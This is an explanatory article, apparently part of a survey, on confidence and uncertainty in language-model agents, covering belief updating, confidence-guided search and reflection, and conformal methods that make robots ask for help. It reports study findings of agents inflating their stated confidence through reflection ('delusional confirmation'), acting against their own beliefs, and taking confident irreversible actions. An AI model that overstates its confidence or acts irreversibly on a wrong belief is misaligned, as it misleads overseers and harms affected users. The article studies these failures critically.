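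Likelihoods from a language model can be wrong too. If the model's estimate is that a look finds the cup 99% of the time instead of 80%, one empty look lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.01 instead of 0.18, and the robot may never check the cabinet again. Errors also build up because each observation multiplies the odds. Five observations that each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1 turn even odds into 32 to 1, but if the model overestimates each as 4 to 1, the result is 1,024 to 1.

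Overconfidence can also make the agent skip a question it should ask. If the true chance that the customer wants a refund is 0.7 but the agent believes it is 0.98, it values an immediate refund at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. This is more than the 9 from asking, so the agent issues the refund, whose true expected value is 1. The calibration problems of single-step confidence therefore remain when the agent plans with a belief.

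A model that updates the belief internally introduces a further error. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read beliefs from the internal activations of three open models during games with hidden information. They compared the changes in belief with the changes Bayes' rule requires. In repeated two-player games, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10, and the models reacted too little to new evidence. In two games that were more complex, it had fallen that far by the third turn. Having a program compute the update avoids this drift, though it can't correct bad likelihoods.

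Even a correct model may be too large to solve. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that finding an exact solution is undecidable for an unlimited number of steps and PSPACE-hard for a fixed number, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist even in the fixed case. With 10 possible actions and 5 possible observations at each step, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, six-step futures. Planners therefore sample some futures or simplify the problem. One shortcut, QMDP, assumes that the agent will know the true state after its next action. In the refund example, QMDP would assign a value of 10 to waiting and 9 to asking, so the agent would wait for an answer without asking the question.

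### Beliefs that don't drive the action

An agent can hold a reasonable belief and still act against it. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's choices with the best response to its own belief about the opponent. The best response would have earned a higher payoff in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, although best responses to its belief would have achieved nearly all of it. The models' choices also fell short of the best responses to the beliefs they stated when asked.

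The result for stated beliefs is more convincing than the probe result. A belief about an opponent's strategy is close to a count of past moves, and a simple predictor trained on the raw game history nearly matched the probe. The probe may therefore show only that the information was in the prompt, whereas a stated belief shows that the model could report it. The models were also told to answer with only the letter of an action, and agents that reason first may do better.

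Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measure the mismatch more directly by splitting the expected loss from an action into two parts:

- the belief-action gap: the value of the best action under the belief, minus the value of the action taken
- the value of perfect information: the expected value if the agent knew the state, minus the value of the best action under the belief

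If the airline agent rebooks the customer despite believing that she probably wants a refund, the gap is 1 − (−11) = 12 and the value of perfect information is 10 − 1 = 9, for a total loss of 21. Better information could remove only the 9, because the agent already had enough information to avoid the other 12.

Okcu and colleagues estimated both parts for 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small model that had to collect a key and pass through a locked door on a 9 × 9 grid. They compared the action the model chose when forced to answer immediately with the action it chose after reasoning.

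| Average per move | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning seems to have brought actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. However, Okcu and colleagues inferred how much the model valued each position from its own moves, and those values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Part of the measured gap between beliefs and actions may therefore be error in the inferred values. The prompt also showed the whole grid, so the model had no hidden state to infer. Three cases show the gap more clearly, though they are only anecdotal. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

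Writing the belief into the prompt doesn't reliably close the gap. When Sobotka and colleagues did this, the models' choices changed a lot, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. This fits Tru-POMDP's poor performance without its planner. Where the states and rewards are clear, as in the refund example, it is safer for a program to compare the expected values and choose the action.

But some departures from the belief are sensible. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) distinguishes harmful departures from strategic ones, such as a bluff, and from justified ones, where the agent uses evidence that the belief leaves out. Suppose the customer mentions that she must be at a wedding on Sunday, but the belief program doesn't read free text. It will still give a refund a probability of 0.7. An agent that offers her a new flight is probably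 right, even though it is acting against the recorded belief.

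## Using confidence to search, backtrack and revise

An agent can plan ahead without a list of the hidden states or their probabilities. It drafts several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the best one, and returns to an earlier option if the scores fall. This is a tree search in which each branch is a different partial run, and the scores determine which branches the agent explores.

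### A small search tree

Suppose the airline agent has to find a Saturday route that the customer's fare allows and that gets her to Rome by 6 p.m. It can look up routes without booking anything. It scores each option by its estimated probability of leading to an acceptable route, and always looks up the unexplored option with the highest score.

| Agent looks up | New options and their scores | Best unexplored option |
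|---|---|---|
| Saturday routes | Direct 0.7, via Paris 0.6, partner airline 0.3 | Direct, 0.7 |
| Direct | Morning flight 0.5, evening flight 0.2 | Via Paris, 0.6 |
| Via Paris | 9 a.m. departure 0.8, noon departure 0.4 | 9 a.m. departure, 0.8 |
| 9 a.m. departure | Complete route 0.9 | Complete route, 0.9 |

After the second look-up, the best direct flight scores only 0.5, so the agent backtracks to the Paris route. An agent that could not backtrack would have continued with the morning flight.

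Now suppose the customer's fare excludes that morning flight, but the agent misreads the rule and scores the flight 0.9. The search continues down this branch, where the seats, times and price all look fine. If the later steps score 0.85, the agent never looks up the Paris route, which it had reasonably scored 0.6.

A wider search is more likely to select an overrated option. If each bad option independently has a 5% chance of being badly overrated, the chance that at least one is overrated is 19% with four bad options and 64% with twenty. The search tends to pick these options because it picks the highest score. Scores that are calibrated on average can therefore be overconfident for the branches the search selects.

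Scores must also be comparable at different depths. Five steps with a confidence of 0.9 each have a product of 0.59, so a search that used the product would abandon them for an untried first step at 0.6. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested how much such products just reflect the length of a run. On ALFWorld runs by GPT-5.1, combining step confidences by a product rule gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but scoring each run by 1 divided by its number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99.

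### Where the methods came from

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, applied this kind of search to step-by-step solutions of written problems. They score a partial solution by a product over its steps:

score = ∏ₜ Pₜ^λ × Cₜ^(1−λ)

Pₜ is the probability the model assigned to the text of step t, and Cₜ is the probability it assigns to "correct" when prompted to judge the step. With λ = 0.5, a step with P = 0.36 and C = 0.81 contributes a factor of 0.54. The search keeps k partial solutions, drafts n continuations of each, and keeps k of the nk results, drawn at random with weights exp(score/τ). A lower temperature τ favours the highest scores more strongly.

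With Codex, an early OpenAI model, the search raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 72.0% to 80.2%. The gain was 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on those with nine or more. Accuracy was 74.5% with one of the two scores alone and 77.1% with the other, but the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about which is which.

The judgements were also wrong in both directions. When asked whether the goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, the model reasoned that the answer was no because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. This reasoning received a high confidence score, but the reference answer was yes. Some correct programs got low scores because their variables had clumsy names.

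Tree of Thoughts, RAP (reasoning via planning) and LATS also extended the idea. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS and compared it with the two earlier methods.

| Method | Score of a branch | Source of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | The model's rating of the partial solution | None |
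| RAP | Rewards from continuations the model imagines | The model's own predictions |
| LATS | The model's rating after a real observation, combined with a consistency score | The environment |

RAP and LATS both use Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against neglected ones. LATS chooses the branch s with the highest value of:

V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the branch's average value so far, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets the weight on exploration. Suppose w = 1 and the parent has had ten visits. A branch with a value of 0.7 and eight visits scores 1.24, while one with a value of 0.5 and two visits scores 1.57, so the search tries the second branch. If that attempt succeeds, with a return of 1, the branch's value rises to (0.5 × 2 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The extra term gives a rarely visited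 branch another chance, and could have done so for the Paris route.

Zhou and colleagues reported that LATS doubled ReAct's performance on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 and solved 92.7% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with GPT-4. The HotpotQA environment gave feedback based on the correct answer, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. Frontier models now score above 90% on both GSM8K and HumanEval in a single attempt, so these results no longer help us judge whether search is worth the extra compute.

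### Revising an action when confidence is low

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a simpler design that revises the next action without exploring whole branches. At each step:

1. The agent drafts an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, 0.85 by default, the agent carries out the action.
3. Otherwise it discards the draft, reads its own explanation in a new prompt, and samples three replacements. It can revise each of them up to three times.
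4. It adds up the stated confidence behind each distinct action and carries out the one with the highest total.
5. It stores the confidence and explanation in its history, so that later steps can take past doubts into account.

For example, the agent searches the shelf if two samples propose doing so, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and a third proposes examining the desk, with a confidence of 0.95. One version of the agent normally reads only the last five steps, but if its confidence is still too low, it reloads the full history and reflects again.

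The main test used 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop, with these success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflexion, after two failed attempts | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Checking every action once | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote over six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Stored confidence only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
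| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

On ALFWorld, the full method solved 20 tasks that ReAct failed, while ReAct solved 5 that the full method failed. A split this uneven is unlikely to occur by chance. In one task, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. ReAct found the bowl and spent the rest of its 50 steps examining it and moving it around the desk. The full method detected that the lamp was missing, searched elsewhere and finished within ten actions.

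Most of the gain came from reflection. Used alone, storing confidence added only 2.1 points on each benchmark, or about three tasks. Matsnev later tested storing confidence separately, with five models and five sets of tasks. Mean success was 28.6% when agents stated their confidence without storing it and 27.8% when they stored it. The difference is probably within the range expected by chance, but the test provides no evidence that storing confidence helps agents succeed.

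A separate threshold test, apparently also on ALFWorld, gave the following results when the agent could read its full history:

| Threshold | Success rate | Steps that triggered reflection | Total steps | Reported model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.1% | 35.2% | 2,880 | 1,013 |
| 0.85 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 2,814 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 92.1% | 77.3% | 2,717 | 2,097 |
| 0.95 | 90.0% | 82.8% | 2,661 | 2,201 |

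Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubled the share of steps that triggered reflection, presumably because the agent often stated values in that range. At 0.90, the setting that *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* recommends, the agent reconsidered more than three-quarters of its steps, so the trigger was hardly selective.

The reported number of calls is also too low. Every step needs at least one call, but fewer calls are reported than steps, and the reported number almost equals the number of reflections. Counting one call for each step and three for each reflection gives at least 5,814 calls at 0.85 and 9,008 at 0.90. By this count, going from 0.85 to 0.90 takes 55% more calls and solves six more of the 140 tasks.

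The paper estimates that an ALFWorld run uses about 1.4 times as many tokens with reflection, and argues that the higher success rate still lowers the number of tokens used per solved task. But at the success rates in the main test, tokens per solved task rise by about 20% (1.4 × 63.6/74.3 = 1.20).

### Better scores or more computation

An agent that samples more actions may succeed more often even if its confidence estimates are useless, so a fair test gives the confidence-guided method and its baseline the same budget. Xie and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compare confidence-guided search with a majority vote over independent solutions at similar token budgets. On GSM8K, the search answered 46.1% of questions correctly using 12,600 tokens per question, while the vote answered 41.8% correctly using 13,900. The search was also more accurate on four other arithmetic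 benchmarks, but it was 0.4 points less accurate on both commonsense benchmarks, where solutions have fewer steps.

The results with Codex are much less favourable. The search that produced a single solution used 27,700 tokens to reach 80.2%, while a majority vote reached 80.4% with 7,400. The search figure rightly includes the extra text the model read for its self-assessments.

The closest baseline in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* is a majority vote over six samples per step. The full method beat it by 4.8 points on ALFWorld and 5.8 on WebShop, or about seven and eight tasks, which could be due to chance. The sampling budgets also differed, because one reflection can take up to nine drafts but many steps need none. The paper has no control agent that reflects equally often but at random steps, so we can't tell whether low confidence identified the right steps to reconsider or whether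 reconsidering any step would have helped as much.

*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two explanations for written mathematics. At each stage, its search drafts a fixed number of continuations, N, split equally among the partial solutions it keeps. The number it keeps, b, varies between settings. With N = 8 and b = 8, the search discards nothing until the end. With b = 2, it keeps only the two best partial solutions at each stage and drafts four continuations of each. Comparing these settings would show whether scores are useful before a solution is complete, although the comparison would also need to include the evaluator's computation.

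The best evidence that scores help agents with tools comes from the earlier comparisons with random choice. Choosing by score worked better than choosing at random, both among Ma and colleagues' drafted actions and among Suvarna and colleagues' finished runs. Both methods chose from the same drafts or runs, so extra sampling can't explain the gain. However, Suvarna and colleagues don't count the computation needed for scoring, and they score finished runs. A search has to score unfinished ones, which Li and colleagues found much harder on long research tasks.

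### Finding errors without outside feedback

Reflection helps only if the model can recognise its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2024) suggesting that language models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback. That work is now old, but newer models still have trouble. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents, for example, struggled when they reviewed their own changes without running any code.

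*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a related problem called "delusional confirmation". Reflection raised stated confidence more than 90% of the time, often by more in failed runs than in successful ones. An agent may therefore drop justified doubts and accept a bad plan. Reflection can also undermine a correct action. One agent found the pen it needed, questioned whether it was a pencil, and then searched a drawer until it ran out of steps.

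The usual reply is that agents can often get feedback from outside the model. A compiler reports invalid code, a test checks what a program does, and a lookup shows whether a booking has changed. LATS, for example, scores an action only after the environment has responded.

Feedback is less useful the more often it accepts wrong results. Suppose half of an agent's programs are correct. If the agent reviews its own programs and approves 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones, its approval raises the probability that a program is correct only from 0.50 to 0.56. If all of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones pass a set of tests, a pass raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.83.

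But when correct solutions are rare, a search can end up accepting wrong programs that its tests fail to catch. If only 5% of drafts are correct and the agent keeps drafting until one passes, the program it accepts is correct 21% of the time (0.05/0.24). Allowing more drafts raises the chance that one passes, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Better tests would help, as would a second set that the search never uses.

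### Undoing text and undoing actions

Tree search has to return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy for many language tasks, because a program can paste the earlier text back into the prompt, and they restrict LATS to tasks where returning is feasible. Pasting text back doesn't undo actions the agent has taken in the outside world. If the airline agent explored three Saturday flights by calling `change_flight` on the live system, it would change the customer's booking three times. It might be able to reverse a flight change for a fee, but it can't unsend an email, and refunding a card doesn't undo an overdraft that the charge caused.

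An agent can avoid these effects by imagining the results, as RAP does, but its predictions may be wrong. If it predicts each reply correctly 95% of the time, independently, only about 60% of ten-step branches will be correct throughout. A sandbox, a separate copy of the system, gives more reliable replies. Even then, the last seat may sell while the agent is searching, so the agent should check the live booking system again before carrying out the chosen plan.

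Confidence-triggered reflection is safer on a live system than tree search because the agent discards a doubtful draft action before executing it. However, reflection can't undo an earlier action, and backtracking uses up steps even where it is possible. Suppose an agent's chance of success has fallen to 0.3 with 20 steps left. An earlier branch would give it a 0.6 chance with 20 steps, but returning there takes 8, and the chance with the remaining 12 is only 0.25. The agent should stay on its current branch, although a search that ignored the steps needed to return would choose the earlier one.

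Lin and colleagues argue that the central problem with agents is mistakes that are early, confident and irreversible. A confidence threshold misses these mistakes because an agent that is sure of a wrong charge never stops to reflect. If a sandbox is available, it is therefore safer to try every irreversible action there first, however confident the agent is. The trial would show whether the system rejects or duplicates a charge, but not whether the customer meant a different Saturday.

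## Conformal planning: robots that ask for help at a chosen error rate

In conformal prediction, the developer chooses an error rate, and the method uses past cases to find a confidence threshold that holds the agent to that rate. At each decision, the agent keeps every option that passes the threshold. If exactly one option remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person. A developer who picks a threshold directly, such as 0.85, can't tell from that number how often the agent will go wrong.

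### A threshold from 99 cases

Suppose a language model assigns a probability to each option open to a kitchen robot. The developer collects a calibration set of 99 past tasks that were not used to train the model and marks the right option in each. A task's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

For an error rate of 10%, split conformal prediction sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if necessary. If this score is 0.65, then in each new task the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

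The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new task could swap places with any calibration task without changing the statistics. The new task's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score, in which case the right option passes the threshold.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl, which is safe to heat, and a metal one, which isn't. With a threshold of 0.35, the robot would respond as follows:

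| Plastic | Metal | Something else | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Plastic | Acts |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Plastic, metal | Asks which bowl |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None | Asks an open question |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Metal | Acts, wrongly |

The last row shows an error of the kind the method permits in up to 10% of tasks. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With a worse model, the 90th score is higher and the threshold lower, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

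A stricter error rate requires more calibration tasks, at least 9 for a 10% error rate and at least 99 for 1%. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the robot has to keep every option.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 tasks, about 6% of calibration sets would give a threshold that keeps the right option in fewer than 85% of new tasks. A developer can guard against this by using more data and calibrating to a stricter error rate than the one they need. With 400 tasks, calibrating to an error rate of about 11% gives 99% confidence that the true rate is no more than 15%.

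### KnowNo step by step

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to language-model planners in a system called KnowNo. At each decision:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D.
2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model reads all five options as a multiple-choice question, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
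4. The program keeps the options that pass the calibrated threshold.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the set. The person picks the right option, describes the right action if the answer is E, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Scoring letters instead of whole sentences prevents a step from scoring higher just because its description is short. Calibrating on whole-sentence probabilities worked poorly in Ren and colleagues' tests.

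The option letters can themselves introduce bias. GPT-3.5 favoured D and E regardless of what they stood for. KnowNo still met its target with this model, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

### Guarantees for several steps

A guarantee for each step is much weaker when applied to the whole task. If each of ten steps has at most a 10% chance of error, the chances add up to a limit of 100% for the task (the union bound), which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 90% chance of completing the task without error, the developer would need 99% at each step, since 10 × 1% = 10%.

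The steps are also not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at step 5 depends on what it did at steps 1 to 4. A threshold calibrated on one set of situations may therefore not suit the situations the robot's own actions lead to.

Ren and colleagues address both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. For each calibration task, they record the probability that the model gives to the right option at each step, assuming that all earlier steps were right, and keep only the lowest. If the right options have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest is 0.4, and the sequence's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With 99 sequences, the 90th smallest score again sets the threshold, which the robot uses at every step. The lowest probability in a sequence passes the threshold exactly when all of them do, so in at least 90% of new tasks the robot's set contains the right option at every step.

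This also handles the shift that the robot's own actions cause. As long as every set so far has contained the right option, the robot has taken the right action, either alone or with help, so its situation still resembles those in the calibration data, which also followed correct actions. Once a set misses the right option, the task counts as a failure, and later steps don't affect the guarantee.

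The sequence-level threshold is looser than the one from the union bound when difficult steps cluster in the same tasks. If ten steps are independent and equally difficult, the two thresholds are nearly the same, because the right option must still pass about 99% of the time at each step (0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90). Calibrating on sequences also needs less data, since a 99% threshold for each step would take at least 99 cases per step.

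When several actions are acceptable, the guarantee requires the person to choose the acceptable option with the highest probability in the set. For example, if someone asks for a soda and both Coke and Sprite would do, they must choose whichever ranks higher. The calibration follows the highest-probability acceptable option at each step, so a different choice could lead the robot into a sequence that the calibration data don't represent.

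### Results on simulated and real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to ambiguous instructions, such as a request to move "a few blocks". Ren and colleagues tested each method in 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall, and the baselines missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. Simple Set, the most direct baseline, uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but doesn't calibrate them. It adds options from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the target. For the most ambiguous instructions, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at some success levels.

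Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots. One sorted three toy food items over several steps, with a target of 75%, and the other did single-step kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%. To make the amount of help comparable, they set Simple Set's level so that it matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

| Robot | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
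|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans on both robots. With 50 sorting trials per method, the standard error is about 6 points, so this result is consistent with the guarantee but isn't a precise test of it. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, but it still asked for help in 92% of sorting trials.

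### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average success rate across tasks. If 80% of tasks are easy and the robot succeeds on 99% of them, it can succeed on only 54% of the difficult ones and still reach 90% overall. Under the guarantee, a burnt-out microwave and a misplaced apple also count as equal failures, and it doesn't account for the burden of a question relative to the harm of an error.

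The guarantee also doesn't give the chance that the robot is right when it acts alone. Suppose the robot asks for help in 80% of tasks and always succeeds in those. It can then fail half of the remaining tasks and still achieve a 90% success rate. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) found a similar pattern when they tested KnowNo with GPT-4 in *Introspective Planning*. The right option was in the set 84.5% of the time, close to the 85% target. But when KnowNo was certain enough to act alone, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35.3% of the time.

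The guarantee holds only if people answer the robot correctly. If the robot asks for help in 80% of tasks and the person misleads it in 5% of those, the success rate can fall by 4 points. The guarantee also depends on the robot being able to carry out its plans. The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, below the 85% target. The model's text input must also describe the scene correctly, so a camera system that overlooks the metal bowl can invalidate the guarantee.

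Exchangeability is the hardest condition to maintain. A calibration set from one kitchen may not suit another, and the threshold must be refitted on newly labelled tasks whenever the model changes. Ren and colleagues took about 1.5 hours to label 400 tasks with single decisions, and 4 hours when the tasks had several steps. That is manageable for sorting toy food, but a software agent's task may take 50 steps, each needing a label.

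### Fewer needless questions

KnowNo often asks for help when the instruction is already clear. Liang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. They first show the model 400 tasks with the valid options marked and have it explain why those options are valid. For a new task, the program finds the three most similar instructions and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about its own options before choosing.

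Of the two versions tested, the conformal version applies the calibrated threshold after the reasoning, while the direct version asks the model which options are valid. The table shows results with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks that include safety hazards. The target for the conformal methods was 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
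| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked when the task was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong or overconfident when acting alone | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe option in the set | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Chose an unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The reasoning removed most of the needless questions and more than halved the share of sets with an unsafe option. It did not make the conformal robot's own actions safer, since the rates of 1.0% and 1.5% differ by only one task (two versus three out of 200).

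The direct version did best on every measure except the overall help rate, where lower isn't necessarily better because some tasks are ambiguous. But it offers no guarantee, so a developer can't assume it will do as well on other tasks. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their conformal method assumes only one option is right, which isn't true when either Coke or Sprite would do. A version that allowed several right answers produced very conservative sets and worked less well.

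A developer can also train the model to work well with conformal prediction. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes robot planners this way and reports smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help than its baselines. The guarantee still depends on the same assumptions.

### Teams of robots

Treating a team as one robot quickly becomes impractical. If each of 15 robots can choose among 28 actions, the team has 28¹⁵, or about 5 × 10²¹, joint actions to score. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) has the robots choose in turn instead. Each robot's model scores that robot's 28 actions given the task and the decisions so far, so a round takes 15 × 28 = 420 scores. The mission becomes one sequence of decisions, and the lowest probability in the sequence again sets a single threshold. Each robot has its own prediction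 set, so a person can see which one needs help.

In simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots, the system, S-ATLAS, produced correct plans 94.6% of the time with a target of 90%, and 96.6% with a target of 95%. Using GPT-3.5, it asked for help in 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively. A low rate per decision can still mean frequent interruptions. At the 90% target, a mission of 24 decisions would have about a two-thirds chance of at least one request if requests were independent.

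With two robots, a 90% target and Llama 3 8B, the help rate was 8% for S-ATLAS and 30% for a central planner that scored all 784 joint actions. The central planner may make one joint decision where S-ATLAS makes two. If so, it is fairer to compare the 30% with S-ATLAS's rate over two decisions, which is up to 16%. Having a model propose a few joint actions, as KnowNo does, takes less computation than scoring them all but fails more often with larger teams. GPT-3.5's four proposals included a valid joint action in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three robots and 20% for ten.

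An uncertain S-ATLAS robot can ask the team to choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. In two of five test cases, this left every robot with a single option. But the guarantee appears to cover an order drawn at random. Retrying until every robot looks certain favors orders that make the robots confident, even if they are wrong. The main experiments didn't use this feature, so their success rates don't show whether it is safe.

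Conformal methods can also filter what robots tell one another. *CommCP* (2026) uses them to calibrate the messages that robots exchange while exploring together.

### Adjusting decisions during use

The methods so far fix the threshold before the robot starts work. A developer could allow for some change in the tasks by calibrating for every distribution of tasks within a set distance of the original. Wang and colleagues suggest this for their robot teams but don't test it.

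Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, remove the exchangeability assumption altogether by adjusting the agent's caution after each decision. Let λₜ be a number that sets how boldly the agent acts at time t, ε the target error rate, and ℓₜ the loss from the decision, between 0 and 1. Then:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose the airline agent acts alone when its confidence is above 1 − λ, starting at λ = 0.2. If ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an error lowers λ by 0.045 and raises the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.845. Each decision without an error lowers the threshold by 0.005, so nine such decisions bring it back to 0.80.

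Adding up the adjustments gives the average loss exactly:

average loss after t decisions = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁) / (ηt)

The average can exceed ε by much only if λ falls very low. But at λ = 0 the agent always asks, and with correct answers it makes no errors, so λ can't fall far below 0. Lekeufack and colleagues need only this kind of fallback: a cautious setting, λˢᵃᶠᵉ, that keeps the average loss at or below the target over any K decisions in a row. They then prove that:

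average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λˢᵃᶠᵉ)/η + K) / t

For the airline agent, with K = 1, the excess is at most 5/t, so the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 20% after 50 decisions and 11% after 500. This holds even if the tasks change or someone chooses them to cause errors. However, the guarantee covers the long-run average, so errors may come in clusters.

In one test, a simulated robot crossed a crowded plaza where the pedestrians' movements came from recordings. It reached its goal in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 for a method that adapted its prediction sets for the pedestrians and avoided those sets. The slower method often stopped the robot after mispredicting someone far away, while the faster one reacted only to people near its path. The faster method avoided collisions at three of the four values of η tested, but adapted too slowly at the smallest and collided. The target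 was an average distance of 2 metres from the nearest person, but even in the runs without a collision, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone.

Lekeufack and colleagues did not test language models, and their rule requires prompt feedback on whether each decision was wrong. A robot can get this feedback immediately by measuring its distance from a pedestrian, but an airline agent may not learn of a wrong booking until a week later, after handling hundreds of other customers at the old threshold.

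### Tool-using agents and pipelines

Lin and colleagues list extending these guarantees to software agents as an open problem, because calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole run and the agent's own actions change what it sees next. Conformal methods for time series allow the data to drift, but Lin and colleagues report that nobody has studied whether these methods work for agents. KnowNo's solution needs labels for the right option at every step and counts a run as failed after the first miss, so it fits poorly with agents that can take many valid paths or repair their mistakes.

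Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate a decision about the whole run instead: whether to accept its result or intervene, for example by searching again or asking a person. They give each step a risk score from 0 to 1, using signals such as weak source support or a tool error, and combine the scores:

run risk = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − Sₙ)

This is the product rule for step confidences again, but it no longer has to give the correct probability, because calibration sets the cut-off. With n finished runs and a target α, the method picks the highest cut-off for which:

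(1 + number of accepted runs that failed) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 runs and a target of 8%, the cut-off can let through at most seven failures. The runs must be exchangeable, but steps within a run may depend on one another in any way.

The 8% limit applies to all runs, not only accepted ones. If the agent accepts 20% of its runs, up to 40% of those could fail without exceeding the limit.

Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, to allow for changes in documents, tools or users. This replaces exchangeability with the assumption that runs with similar recorded features carry similar risks, and the bound weakens as the runs drift. The table compares three versions on data that shifted partway through. Each cell shows the share of post-shift runs that the agent accepted and that failed, then the overall intervention rate. The target was 8%.

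| Test | Final answer only | Whole run | Whole run, adjusted for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% / 57% | 1.3% / 64% | 0.6% / 68% |
| Passage retrieval | 31.7% / 45% | about 0% / 68% | about 0% / 69% |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 12.2% / 59% | 1.0% / 55% | 1.0% / 58% |

Scoring the whole run accounts for nearly all the improvement. The drift adjustment adds little improvement and leads to more interventions. Part of the improvement comes from the definition of failure, since a run fails if any of its steps does, even when the final answer is right. A score based only on the final answer can't detect such failures. The high intervention rates would also be burdensome.

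In another simulated test, the bound for drifting data was too loose to be useful. After the shift, the agent accepted a wrong result in only 0.3% of runs, but the bound was typically 75.5%, which is the 8% target plus an estimated margin of 67.5 points for drift and limited data.

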